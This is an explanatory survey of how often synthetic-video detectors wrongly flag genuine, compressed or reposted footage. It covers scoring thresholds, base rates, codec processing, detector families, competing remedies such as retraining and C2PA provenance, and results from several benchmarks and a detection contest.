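# False positive rates of synthetic media detection on genuine compressed video

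## What a false positive is and how genuine video is processed

Synthetic media detection means examining an image, audio recording or video to decide whether artificial intelligence (AI) generated or altered it. People do this by eye or with detectors, which are programs that score how likely it is that AI generated or altered a video. Both methods sometimes miss fakes and sometimes label genuine footage as fake. Researchers call the second error a false positive.

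Genuine video is footage that a camera recorded and whose content nobody has altered, even if it has been compressed or reposted many times. Hardly any video online is still in its original state. The phone removes noise and compresses the file, then an editing app compresses it again, and so does every platform it passes through. A detector receives only the final version, and many detectors examine fine detail that this processing changes.

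### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector's score usually runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning more likely fake. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the detector flags every video that scores above it. Some teams use 0.5. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the Gap* when they tested detectors on videos from Facebook and YouTube, and they later suspected that the fixed threshold had distorted one of their results. Default thresholds also differ widely between detectors. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors at their released settings and found that some passed almost every video as genuine and others flagged almost every video.

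Two kinds of video and two possible verdicts give four outcomes:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video | true positive | false negative |
| Genuine video | false positive | true negative |

The two rates that matter most come from the two rows of that table:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all fake videos}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all genuine videos}}$$

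The false positive rate is calculated from genuine videos only, so it stays the same whether fakes make up 1% or 70% of the videos a detector examines. Papers differ in which class they call positive, so the same term can refer to different rates. Montibeller and colleagues treat real videos as the "positive" class, so their "true positive rate" on real videos is one minus the false positive rate defined here. Liu and colleagues report the same quantity as a "true negative rate".

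Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine video, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

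AUC doesn't show a detector's false positive rate at a given threshold, which matters to a wrongly accused person, or how many fakes the detector catches when that rate is low. For example, two detectors could both have an AUC of 0.65. Detector A scores 30% of fakes higher than any genuine clip and the other 70% no differently from genuine clips. Detector B scores every fake above the lowest-scoring 30% of genuine clips and no differently from the other 70%. If each threshold is set to flag 1% of genuine clips, Detector A catches about 31% of fakes and Detector B catches about 1.4%, while random scores would catch 1%.

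That last measure is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues report it alongside AUC, arguing that forensic work needs few false alarms because each one wrongly casts doubt on someone's real video. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a looser rate in *Where the Real Clips Came From*. They set each threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the genuine clips in its training benchmark (a standard test collection), then count how many genuine clips from elsewhere it flags.

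Measuring a low false positive rate takes many genuine clips. Roughly 3,000 of the 10,000 clips Liu and colleagues assembled are genuine, so about 30 clips determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that with 500 genuine clips, a measured rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 7%.

### What a single flag is worth

Neither rate answers the question a moderator or a judge will ask, which is how likely a flagged video is to be fake. The answer is the precision, the share of flagged videos that are in fact fake, and it depends on a third number: the base rate, meaning the share of all examined videos that are fake. If TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates and *b* for the base rate, then

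$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)}$$

If 1% of 1,000,000 clips are fake, there are 10,000 fakes and 990,000 genuine clips. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine clips will correctly flag 9,000 clips and wrongly flag 49,500. Its precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, so about 15% of the clips it flags are fake and about 85% are genuine.

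Keep the detector the same and change only the base rate, and the value of a flag swings from almost nothing to near certainty:

| Fakes among 1,000,000 clips | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |

When fakes are rare, catching more of them barely raises precision. If the detector caught all 10,000 fakes in the 1% case, its precision would rise only to about 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% while still catching 90% of the fakes would raise it to about 48%.

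The likelihood ratio, which courts use for other kinds of forensic evidence, gives the same result. It is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 90% over 5%, or 18. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Odds of 1 fake to 99 genuine clips become 18 to 99, which is the same 15% chance that a flagged clip is fake.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a detector. The detector in the example is right about 95% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% of the clips are fake. Test collections have the opposite imbalance. About 70% of the clips in the Liu benchmark are fake, so a program that called everything fake would be right about 70% of the time. Precision measured on such a collection would overstate a detector's precision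 on a platform where fakes are scarce.

### Inside the camera

CMOS sensors, a common type of camera sensor, read out a video frame one row of pixels at a time, so a fast object looks skewed (*Rethinking Video with a Universal Event-Based Representation*, 2024). Photographers call this rolling shutter. *Estimating sub-frame time differences in camera image sequences* (2026) reports an average delay of 6.58 microseconds between rows for one smartphone. At that rate, a frame of 1,080 rows takes about 7 milliseconds to read. A tall vehicle that crosses a 1,920-pixel-wide frame in half a second moves about 27 pixels while the frame is being read, enough to make it appear to lean.

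In low light, a phone can expose each frame for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal (a higher ISO setting), which makes grain more visible. It usually does some of both.

The raw readings then go through an image signal processor, a chip that turns them into a picture. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists the usual stages: noise reduction, demosaicing (each pixel on the sensor records one colour, and the chip fills in the others from its neighbours), several colour and brightness adjustments, and compression. This list is simplified, and a modern chip can have hundreds of proprietary stages.

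Noise reduction mixes frames together. *Euphrates* (2018) describes a common method, which estimates how pixels have moved since the previous frame and replaces noisy pixels with their clean counterparts from that frame. Part of the image in frame 50 therefore comes from frame 49. Electronic stabilisation uses the same motion estimates.

Phones also run neural networks on video. *Efficient Real-Time Raw-to-Raw Denoising for Extreme Low-Light Ultra HD Video*, by Pochimireddy, Sahoo and colleagues, deals with neural noise reduction for 4K and 8K footage shot on mobile devices in near darkness. Google advertises Pixel phones that reduce noise on the device and can then send the clip to the company's cloud AI for further processing. Such footage still counts as genuine as long as the processing doesn't change what it shows. But a neural network has computed its pixels, so if a detector that looks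 for signs of neural networks flags it, that is not obviously an error. The definition gets hard to apply if the network invents detail, such as a legible letter on a blurred number plate.

Last, the phone compresses the result. Apple recommends recording in HEVC, a codec (a method of compressing and decompressing video), and offers the older H.264 codec under the "Most Compatible" setting. HEVC has been the default on most Apple devices since iOS 11, according to Microsoft's *Upload HEIF and HEVC photos and videos to OneDrive*. In both modes, the owner's first copy of the video is already compressed.

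### How H.264 compresses a clip

One second of uncompressed video at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 30 frames a second and three bytes per pixel takes about 187 megabytes. H.264, a 2003 standard that is still the most widely used codec, reduces that to a megabyte or two by storing as little as possible of what the player can compute. HEVC works the same way, with larger blocks and more options.

The encoder, the program that compresses the video, first separates brightness from colour. It usually keeps only a quarter of the colour samples, because human eyes are less sensitive to fine colour detail. It then sorts frames into three types. It codes an I-frame on its own, like a photograph. It predicts a P-frame from an earlier frame, and a B-frame typically from an earlier and a later one, so it stores little more than what changed. The frames from one I-frame up to the next are called a group of pictures.

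To predict a frame, the encoder divides it into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which it can split further, and searches a reference frame for the patch that best matches each block. It records the offset to that patch as a motion vector. The vector does not necessarily show real movement, because the encoder chooses the patch by how well it matches. On a blank wall, the best match may lie in a direction in which nothing moved.

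Next the encoder subtracts the matched patch from the actual block. If almost nothing remains, it can skip the block and have the player copy the old patch. Otherwise it transforms the remainder, typically in squares of 4 × 4 pixels. The transform converts the 16 pixel differences in each square into 16 coefficients, one for their average and the others for patterns that range from coarse to fine. This step loses no significant information.

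The main loss comes from quantization, which divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. For example, four coefficients might be 83, −14, 6 and −3. With a step of 10 they become 8, −1, 1 and 0, and the player multiplies back to get 80, −10, 10 and 0. With a step of 20 the player gets 80, −20, 0 and 0. The large, coarse pattern survives, but the faint ones disappear. Sensor grain and many of the traces that generators leave are faint, fine patterns. H.264 has 52 quantization settings, and the step doubles every six settings.

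The encoder rounds each block separately, which can leave visible seams between neighbouring blocks. A deblocking filter smooths these seams by comparing the pixels on either side of each block edge. It softens jumps small enough to have come from rounding, but treats larger jumps as real edges in the scene and leaves them alone. The encoder predicts later frames from the smoothed version, so the smoothing affects those frames too.

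People who compress video rarely choose quantization steps by hand. They set a constant rate factor (CRF), a quality target for the whole file that the encoder meets by adjusting the step from frame to frame. The *H.264 Video Encoding Guide* for FFmpeg, a widely used free video tool, gives a scale from 0 to 51 with a default of 23, where lower values mean higher quality. Video encoded at 17 or 18 looks the same as the source or nearly so, and adding 6 roughly halves the file size. File size also depends on the content, so at the same CRF a talking head against a plain wall needs far fewer bits than a crowd in the rain.

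The video coding standard specifies how a player must decode a file but leaves the encoder free to choose how to produce it. Two encoders given the same clip can choose different frame types and motion vectors. A file therefore contains traces of the software that made it, separate from the video's content.

### Editing, upload and repost

The owner of the street clip now trims it and adds a caption. The editing app decodes the file into pixels, makes the changes and compresses the result. Decoding a video and compressing it again is called re-encoding. The second encoder encodes the first encoder's rounding errors as part of the scene and adds its own. A frame that was a self-contained I-frame may become a heavily compressed B-frame. Instagram once tried to improve the quality of videos copied from Facebook by reprocessing the Facebook encodings with its own settings, but gained less than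 it had hoped because, as Peterman writes on Instagram's site, "processing encodings twice significantly degrades quality".

An app can compress a video again before uploading it. *SVE* (Huang, Ang and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook's app re-encoded a video on the phone when the file was large, the connection was slow and the phone was capable of it. Facebook's servers then checked the upload, repaired faulty metadata and re-encoded the video at several bitrates, so that each viewer could stream the best version their connection allowed. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it received over a billion video uploads a day. It turns each one into a set of versions that can differ in resolution, codec, frame rate and quality, and the player switches between them as the connection changes. Two people who save the same post may therefore get different files, and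 a detector may score those files differently.

Platforms do not publish their settings, so researchers infer them. Montibeller and colleagues upload fewer than 50 videos per resolution and download the results. They then re-encode each original at the platform's output size, trying CRF values from 21 upward until the bitrate drops to that of the platform's copy. The value that does it becomes their estimate. Since they match only the bitrate, and always with H.264, the result approximates the platform's encoder without reproducing it. Liu and colleagues derived their own profiles from real uploads to six services:

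| Platform | Codec | Highest resolution and frame rate | CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | HEVC | 720p, 30 per second | 10 |
| TikTok | HEVC | 1080p, 60 per second | 20 |
| WhatsApp | H.264 (Baseline) | 720p, 60 per second | 24 |
| RedNote | H.264 (High) | 720p, 30 per second | 22 |
| WeChat | H.264 (High) | 720p, 30 per second | 22 |
| X | H.264 (High) | 720p, 30 per second | 23 |

CRF values for HEVC and H.264 are on slightly different scales, so the top two rows are not directly comparable with the rest. Downscaling to 720p matters as much as the codec, because it removes eight of every nine pixels from a 4K clip. The "Baseline" variant of H.264 that WhatsApp uses has no B-frames, so a clip received through WhatsApp has a different internal structure from one saved from X.

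When a viewer downloads a clip and posts it somewhere else, it is processed again, starting from a lower-quality copy. Liu and colleagues simulate this with chains of 1, 5, 10 or 20 re-encodes across mixed platforms, with 40% of clips re-encoded once and 10% re-encoded twenty times. They chose these proportions rather than deriving them from counts of how often real clips are reposted.

### What detectors read

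How likely a detector is to mistake a genuine clip for a fake after this processing depends on what the detector examines. Liu and colleagues sort detectors into four families on that basis.

Some detectors look for pixel-level traces. A video generator typically builds a small internal version of the scene and enlarges it to full size, which leaves faint regular patterns in the finest detail. WaveRep, a 2025 detector that appears in much of the recent testing, looks for such traces. FIRE, another detector of this type, relies on the errors a generative model makes when it reconstructs a frame. These detectors depend on the fine patterns that quantization discards first.

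Other detectors measure change between frames. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so a clip forms a path whose shape the detector measures. ReStraV measures how straight the path is. D3 measures how the frame-to-frame change itself changes, much as acceleration measures change in speed, and needs no training on fakes. Anything that disturbs the timing or sharpness of successive frames, such as a camera repeatedly adjusting its focus, can alter the path.

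A third approach applies a small classifier to general image features from a large network trained for another purpose, often CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. UFD, RINE and GenD work this way and score each frame separately, so they have no information about motion.

The newest detectors use vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text and answer in words. *Skyra* (2025) was built for this task using videos in which people had marked visible flaws. Its catalogue of flaws has two main categories: poor rendering, such as odd texture or lighting, and violations of how the world works, such as an object that vanishes or an effect without a cause. General-purpose models can also do the task when asked. *Verus-Insight* (2026) instructs nine such models to rely on concrete visual evidence "rather than the overall style or quality of the video", and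 to say so if they find no reliable flaws. A verbal answer has no threshold to adjust, so Liu and colleagues compute a score as the log probability the model assigns to "fake" minus the log probability it assigns to "real".

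## Four views of what detectors can be trusted to do

Nearly everyone who works with detectors agrees that cameras and platforms damage the evidence detectors rely on, but they disagree about the remedy. Some researchers want to train detectors on damaged video and reset their thresholds. Others think that software that examines only the video is close to the limit of what it can do. Fact-checkers and human rights workers want trained people to decide, using a detector's score as one clue among several. A coalition of technology and media companies, along with some forensic examiners, would rather prove which footage is genuine than look for fakes.

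### Better training and better thresholds

The engineers usually attribute false positives to bad training. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training set from the genuine clips, which may have nothing to do with AI. *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the WaveRep detector, describes a public collection whose genuine videos use an older codec, MPEG-4 Part 2, while most of its fakes use H.264. A detector can score well on that collection by recognising the codec, but it would then be likely to label an ordinary H.264 phone clip as fake.

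They respond by making genuine and fake training clips match in everything except the traces of generation. They make the fakes by running genuine clips through a generator's autoencoder, the component that shrinks a video to a small internal version and enlarges it again. The result looks the same to a viewer but carries the generator's traces. They also compress the fakes with the same codec as the genuine clips.

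Corvi and colleagues control which traces the detector learns. Compression removes fine detail and, because it works in blocks, adds regular horizontal and vertical patterns to genuine and fake video alike. A detector that relies on those patterns can mistake compression for generation. They found that moderately fine diagonal patterns survive compression better, so in some training fakes they replace the coarse, horizontal and vertical components with those of the matching genuine clip. This leaves the detector little except the diagonal patterns to learn from.

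They chose such faint traces because they expect visible errors to disappear as generators improve. The enlarging step leaves similar marks in all the generators they examined, so a detector trained on one generator's output could recognise the output of many others.

That training lacks video that has been through a platform. Montibeller and colleagues try to supply it by applying their estimates of a platform's settings to a whole training collection on their own machines, which avoids the platform's upload limits. Detectors tuned on these emulated copies did about as well as detectors tuned on real downloads, although the gain from tuning came mostly from catching more fakes rather than from clearing more genuine clips.

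The other half of the remedy is recalibration. Corvi and colleagues noticed that many detectors have a high AUC but poor accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Such a detector ranks videos well, but its threshold is in the wrong place. To correct it, a user can collect genuine clips of the kind the detector will meet, score them, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them, say, score above it. This requires no fakes and no retraining. A very high false positive rate at the default threshold may therefore be a poor measure of what the detector could do.

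Corvi and colleagues' method isn't designed to look for errors in motion, and they accept that a new kind of generator might force them to adapt or retrain it.

### The limits of judging from the video alone

Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that the usual approach, which they call "passive detection", "may have reached its limits". In passive detection, software judges a file from its contents, with no signal planted in it beforehand.

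Part of their case comes from tests of 18 detectors, none of which caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate. Each family of detectors relies on a clue that ordinary use of video spoils. Repeated re-encoding removes fine traces, including the diagonal ones WaveRep uses. Detectors that measure change between frames still work after re-encoding, but camera effects such as autofocus hunting can cause them to make mistakes. Vision-language models check whether a scene makes sense, and they miss many fabricated clips of war and crime, perhaps because real footage of such events is also chaotic and badly shot.

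The rest is an argument about where generators are heading. If a generator's output matches real video both in its fine statistics and in what it depicts, a detector has nothing left to find. A standard result in statistics makes this exact. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the genuine and fake videos that a detector meets. It is 0 if the two populations are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then for every detector and every threshold,

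$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le D$$

If *D* is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of genuine clips can catch at most 11% of fakes, however it was trained. Recalibration moves the threshold but can't raise that limit. Re-encoding genuine and fake clips in the same way may lower *D* but can't raise it.

The weak point is that *D* is unknown for real video. Poor results from 18 detectors don't rule out a better one. Liu and colleagues allow for this. They recommend training on re-encoded video and combining several kinds of evidence, and they note that generated clips still break physical rules in ways that viewers notice.

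For when that stops working, they propose a watermark, a hidden signal that the generator puts into its output. The generator would build the signal into the random noise from which it makes a video and couldn't produce coherent frames without it, so removing the watermark would ruin the picture. They think the watermark is most needed for genuine footage that someone has only relit or edited in places, which most detectors already struggle with. The scheme depends on the makers of generators taking part.

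### People who trace sources

*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a guide to evaluating detectors from WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, treats a detector's result as one piece of evidence among several. A detector estimates whether a recording resembles AI output, while a fact-checker wants to know whether the event happened, and where and when. A true report can have an AI voiceover, and a genuine clip can circulate with the wrong date.

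The other pieces come from tracing, in which investigators look for earlier copies and for other footage of the same event. They also compare buildings with satellite images, work out the time of day from shadows and talk to witnesses. Most of this doesn't need the fine detail that compression destroys, because a landmark, for example, is still recognisable after a clip has been sent through WhatsApp twice.

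Tracing matters most when someone has to defend a genuine recording. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his speech as a deepfake. A detector could at best have reported no sign of AI, which is weak evidence, because proving that nobody manipulated a video is harder than finding a manipulation. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, anlen (2025) relied on the footage itself, which showed several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. Since 2023 WITNESS has run a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. In another Ghanaian case, the specialists' own analysis showed that their detection tool had given a false positive on an audio recording of the president.

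Others have reached similar conclusions. Oren Etzioni founded the non-profit TrueMedia.org, which has since moved to Georgetown University, to identify deepfakes during the 2024 election season. Its page *For Teams* offered access to multiple detectors and to analysts in the United States who checked the results. In Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024), Etzioni told listeners that nothing replaces common sense. Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, which grew out of workshops in 2020, argues for local knowledge because journalists and human rights defenders can judge why someone altered a recording and how it will affect its audience.

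In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, an article for investigative journalists, anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS call detectors a possible starting point and warn against treating them as a one-stop solution. But they also call detectors indispensable. If someone fabricates a phone call, there may be no second recording, no location to match and no earlier copy, and a detector may be all the fact-checker has.

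### Proving that genuine video is genuine

In *Tackling deepfakes*, Epstein wants investigators to be able to recognise genuine video without having to know every kind of fake, just as watermarks let people recognise real banknotes. Epstein is a former police detective who works for the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, and thinks detectors are falling behind the people who make deepfakes. Epstein also thinks the more pressing problem in court is that people dismiss genuine evidence as unreliable, and that a detector built to find fakes is the wrong tool for this.

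The largest effort of this kind is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose backers include technology companies and news organisations. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains how the system works. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to each file, stating how it made the file and whether it used AI. Supporting software then adds an entry for each edit. If anyone alters the record, or changes the video without adding an entry, the signature is no longer valid.

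A signature check is attractive because it doesn't involve guessing from pixels, so grain, rolling shutter, a phone's noise reduction and the quality of the latest generator don't affect whether a signature is valid. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, explains that a valid signature shows who vouches for the file and that nobody has tampered with it since it was signed. Whether to believe the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

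Screenshots and careless re-exporting can strip the record, so C2PA suggests two backups. A watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the record, and a fingerprint, a value computed from the picture or sound, can match a stripped file to its record. Young and colleagues have little confidence in fingerprints for this purpose, but they think a securely signed record linked to a watermark can support high-confidence checks under defined conditions.

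Supporters can also point to growing use. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes cameras that create these records at capture, and newsrooms and studios that keep them throughout their work. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. This could matter a good deal, since a record is of little use to viewers if the platform drops it on upload.

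Epstein, however, finds that C2PA has not proven effective in criminal investigations. Epstein prefers to examine the file's structure, which can identify the recording device and show whether other software has since saved the file. This works on unsigned footage. Magnet sells a product that does this, so Epstein has a commercial interest in the argument.

### What the four views share

anlen writes that "no single tool is sufficient", and C2PA uses almost the same words about its own techniques. Liu and colleagues want compression-aware training, as the engineers do, and watermarks as well. Both they and Corvi and colleagues warn against trusting a detector's default threshold. Even Etzioni's side of the debate has produced evidence for retraining: *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark that Etzioni co-wrote, found that open-source detectors did poorly on deepfakes from real circulation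 and improved markedly after training on them.

The people behind these views also overlap. anlen and Wojciak thank Luisa Verdoliva, who co-wrote *Seeing What Matters*, for comments on their guide, along with Epstein and Thomas Roca, who co-wrote the Microsoft study. *MNW benchmark* (Alimardani, Anlen and colleagues, 2025) is a joint effort by WITNESS, Microsoft and Northwestern University to build a test collection for improving detectors, which includes suspicious recordings that journalists came across in their work.

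WITNESS and Epstein also worry about the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. They can use any false positive to support their claim.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people have different uses for detectors in mind. An investigator can spend a week tracing one video, but a platform that receives a billion uploads a day cannot spend that long on each.

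### Where they part

Five questions divide them.

1. **How often do detectors flag genuine video?** The answer varies with the detector, the threshold and the genuine clips that the testers choose, and the engineers and the pessimists choose very different clips.

2. **Does compression cause the false positives, or does the camera?** The WITNESS writers warn that compressed copies can give false results. Liu and colleagues trace many false alarms to camera effects. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026), simulated reposting pushed one group of detectors towards answering "real", which would mean fewer false positives and more missed fakes. If the camera is to blame, training on re-encoded video treats the wrong cause.

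3. **Does recalibration cure them?** It needs genuine clips that resemble the ones the detector will meet. The method in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) kept to its target false positive rate when they did and overshot when they did not. A platform can sample its own uploads. A court may have one video with an unknown history.

4. **Do people do better?** Watching a clip and tracing its source are different skills. A test in which volunteers judge clips by eye says little about an investigator who can search for other footage, and success at tracing says little about the moderator who has only a few seconds.

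5. **Do watermarks and signed records avoid the problem, or move it?** C2PA advises caution about files without valid records, and plenty of genuine footage has none. Young and colleagues describe attacks that make authentic media look synthetic, and they say that a conventional offline camera can't produce a high-confidence record. anlen and Wojciak doubt that any provenance standard can become universal.

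## How often detectors flag genuine video

Published false positive rates for genuine video range from 0% to 100%. Detectors at either extreme are almost useless because they label nearly everything real or nearly everything fake. A false positive rate therefore means little without the share of fakes that the same detector catches at the same threshold.

### Eighteen detectors on reposted video

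Liu and colleagues built the Reality Perception Gap benchmark to test detectors on video as people encounter it online. About 3,000 of its 10,000 clips are genuine. More than half of the source footage shows crime, disasters, surveillance and war. The team collected this footage from YouTube because earlier benchmarks omitted such events and fabricated clips of them do the most harm. The rest comes from two public collections, HowTo100M (instructional videos) and OpenVid-HD. Some of the genuine footage has visible camera effects, such as autofocus hunting, in which the picture drifts in and out of focus as the lens searches for its subject.

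The team made fakes by giving a generator the first frame of a real video and a caption. They also edited real videos to replace the person, change the lighting or extend them with generated footage. The fakes therefore cover the same subjects as the genuine clips. The team then put every clip through the chains of simulated reposts described earlier.

To stop detectors and people from guessing the answer from unrelated clues, the team cut each genuine clip to the length of a fake made from the same source, stripped the metadata, cropped 30% of the clips, sped up or slowed down 40%, and gave 5% a green tint that imitates a decoding fault. These changes apply to the genuine clips too, so some of them have been altered more than an ordinary repost would be. A detector that measures motion may well flag a genuine clip that plays at the wrong speed, so the benchmark could overstate that detector's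 false positive rate.

The table turns the true negative rates that Liu and colleagues measured at each detector's released threshold into false positive rates:

| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes caught | Likelihood ratio | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| MM-Det | 97.5% | 95.6% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| SPLIT | 68.4% | 80.6% | 1.2 | 0.9% |
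| VideoFACT | 52.1% | 62.6% | 1.2 | 1.1% |
| STALL | 48.7% | 51.3% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| D3 | 43.9% | 73.9% | 1.7 | 1.3% |
| FreqNet | 34.0% | 34.9% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| VideoVeritas | 18.0% | 27.4% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Li et al. | 11.7% | 21.0% | 1.8 | 3.2% |
| ARGUS | 8.3% | 14.7% | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 5.4% | 13.8% | 2.6 | 3.0% |
| BusterX++ | 3.5% | 8.7% | 2.5 | 4.0% |
| UFD | 3.5% | 4.1% | 1.2 | 1.1% |
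| Skyra-RL | 2.5% | 27.5% | 11 | 11.4% |
| AIGVDet | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| GenD | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| WaveRep | 0.5% | 11.9% | 24 | 14.1% |
| RINE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 1.3% |

Seven of the 18 detectors flagged at least a third of the genuine clips. FIRE flagged every clip in the benchmark as fake, and MM-Det flagged nearly every one. For six of the seven, the likelihood ratio is between 1.0 and 1.2, so a flag barely changes the odds that a clip is fake. The seventh, D3, does somewhat better. If half the clips in a collection are fake, a flag from D3 raises the chance that a clip is fake from 50% to 63%. D3 still flagged 44% of the genuine clips, partly because of camera effects, while human volunteers flagged about a third of the genuine clips in a small sample.

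### Why a low rate can be a bad sign

Eight detectors flagged fewer than 6% of the genuine clips, but they also caught few of the fakes. RINE flagged about 3 of the 3,000 genuine clips and about 28 of the 7,000 fakes. GenD flagged about 30 genuine clips and 110 fakes. AIGVDet was three times as likely to flag a genuine clip as a fake one, so a flag from it was weak evidence that the clip was genuine.

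This happens because developers set the threshold using the video they have at hand, which is usually cleaner than reposted video and comes from older generators. On unfamiliar clips, the scores can drift up or down together. If they all fall below the threshold, the detector passes every clip, including the fakes, and its false positive rate is zero. If they all rise above it, the detector catches every fake but also flags every genuine video. Liu and colleagues describe both outcomes as collapse to one class.

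Detectors also leaned towards "real" on a separate collection of crisis footage. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* combines 1,830 genuine clips with 16,056 generated ones. BusterX++, a vision-language model trained to spot generated video, caught between 4% and 9% of the fakes. Such specially trained models caught 46% of fakes on average, but 1.4% after a simulation of the full course of sharing on social media.

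Only WaveRep and Skyra-RL combined a low false positive rate with flags that were useful evidence of a fake. WaveRep's likelihood ratio of 24 is imprecise because it is based on about 15 wrongly flagged clips. The confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.2% to 0.8%, or about 6 to 24 clips, which puts the ratio between about 15 and 60. WaveRep missed 88% of the fakes, and Skyra-RL missed 72%.

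Setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the genuine clips removes the effect of poorly chosen defaults. At that setting, WaveRep caught 14% of the fakes, Skyra-RL 11%, and no other detector more than 4%. Eleven of the 18 caught less than 2%, about what random scores would catch. D3 is one of these despite having the highest AUC (0.69), because its highest-scoring genuine clips score as high as its highest-scoring fakes. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in most of the vision-language models, which label most videos real but rank some genuine ones among the videos most likely to be fake, so a very high score is weaker evidence of a fake than it seems.

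These figures also somewhat overstate performance in practice, because the thresholds come from the benchmark's own genuine clips. A user who sets a threshold in advance, on different video, cannot expect a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

### A blind contest in which teams chose their own thresholds

Testing detectors at their released thresholds may be unfair to those whose developers never meant them for reposted video. The SAFE challenge, a 2025 contest, avoided part of that problem by letting teams choose their own thresholds. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 teams submitted more than 600 programs over 90 days. The organisers ran the programs on their own machines without internet access, so the teams never saw the clips, but they did receive anonymised scores on part of the collection.

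The collection held 1,064 genuine clips from 21 sources, about 50 from each. The sources included drone footage, lectures, dashcams, wildlife cameras, talk shows and phone videos. The fakes came from 13 generators, most of which started from a frame of a genuine clip. In a second task, the organisers altered a smaller set of clips in 14 ways, among them compression with three codecs, resizing, blur, added captions, and filming the video off a screen with another camera. Trapeznikov and colleagues give the share of genuine clips that each program passed, which converts to these rates:

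| Team | Genuine flagged, unaltered | Fakes caught, unaltered | Genuine flagged, altered | Fakes caught, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | 12% | 84% | 18% | 66% |
| ISPL-Realynx | 16% | 86% | 41% | 82% |
| LEmma1727 | 17% | 81% | 34% | 74% |
| DASH | 10% | 77% | 25% | 71% |
| Truebees | 12% | 66% | 27% | 59% |
| Organisers' baseline | 32% | 68% | 25% | 44% |

On unaltered clips, the top five teams wrongly flagged between one in ten and one in six genuine clips and caught most of the fakes. These are the best results here for detectors on varied footage. After ordinary processing, all five flagged more genuine clips and caught fewer fakes. GRIP-UNINA's likelihood ratio fell from 7 to about 3.7, and ISPL-Realynx's from more than 5 to 2. The 1,176 genuine clips in this second task come from only 84 different videos, each altered in 14 ways, so its percentages are less certain than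 they would be with 1,176 different videos.

The winning entry came from the University of Naples Federico II and used the training method behind WaveRep. In this contest it flagged 12% of the genuine clips and caught 84% of the fakes. WaveRep itself flagged 0.5% of the genuine clips and caught 12% of the fakes in the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built. The programs are not identical, since the contest entry combined several networks, but the gap shows that a method's false positive rate depends heavily on how it is tested. The generators, the number of re-encodes and the threshold all differed.

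Rates also varied with the kind of genuine footage. Trapeznikov and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for the genuine clips from each source. The top five teams averaged 0.97 on wildlife cameras but only 0.80 on talk shows and 0.78 on dashcams. The ISPL-Realynx entry scored 0.99 on footage from before the digital age but 0.49 on dashcams, about the same as guessing. The dashcam clips ran at 10 frames a second in the older MPEG-4 codec, while nearly all the other clips used H.264 at 25 frames or more. That may be another case of a detector reacting to file format, but the contest didn't test this separately.

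Detectors gave more false alarms on genuine video that had been refilmed from a screen, which the organisers had not expected. People often share footage this way, for example by filming a television with a phone.

No entry worked at a false positive rate below 1%. Trapeznikov and colleagues conclude that running detection across the whole internet would still leave users "flooded with false alarms".

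### False positives on clean clips

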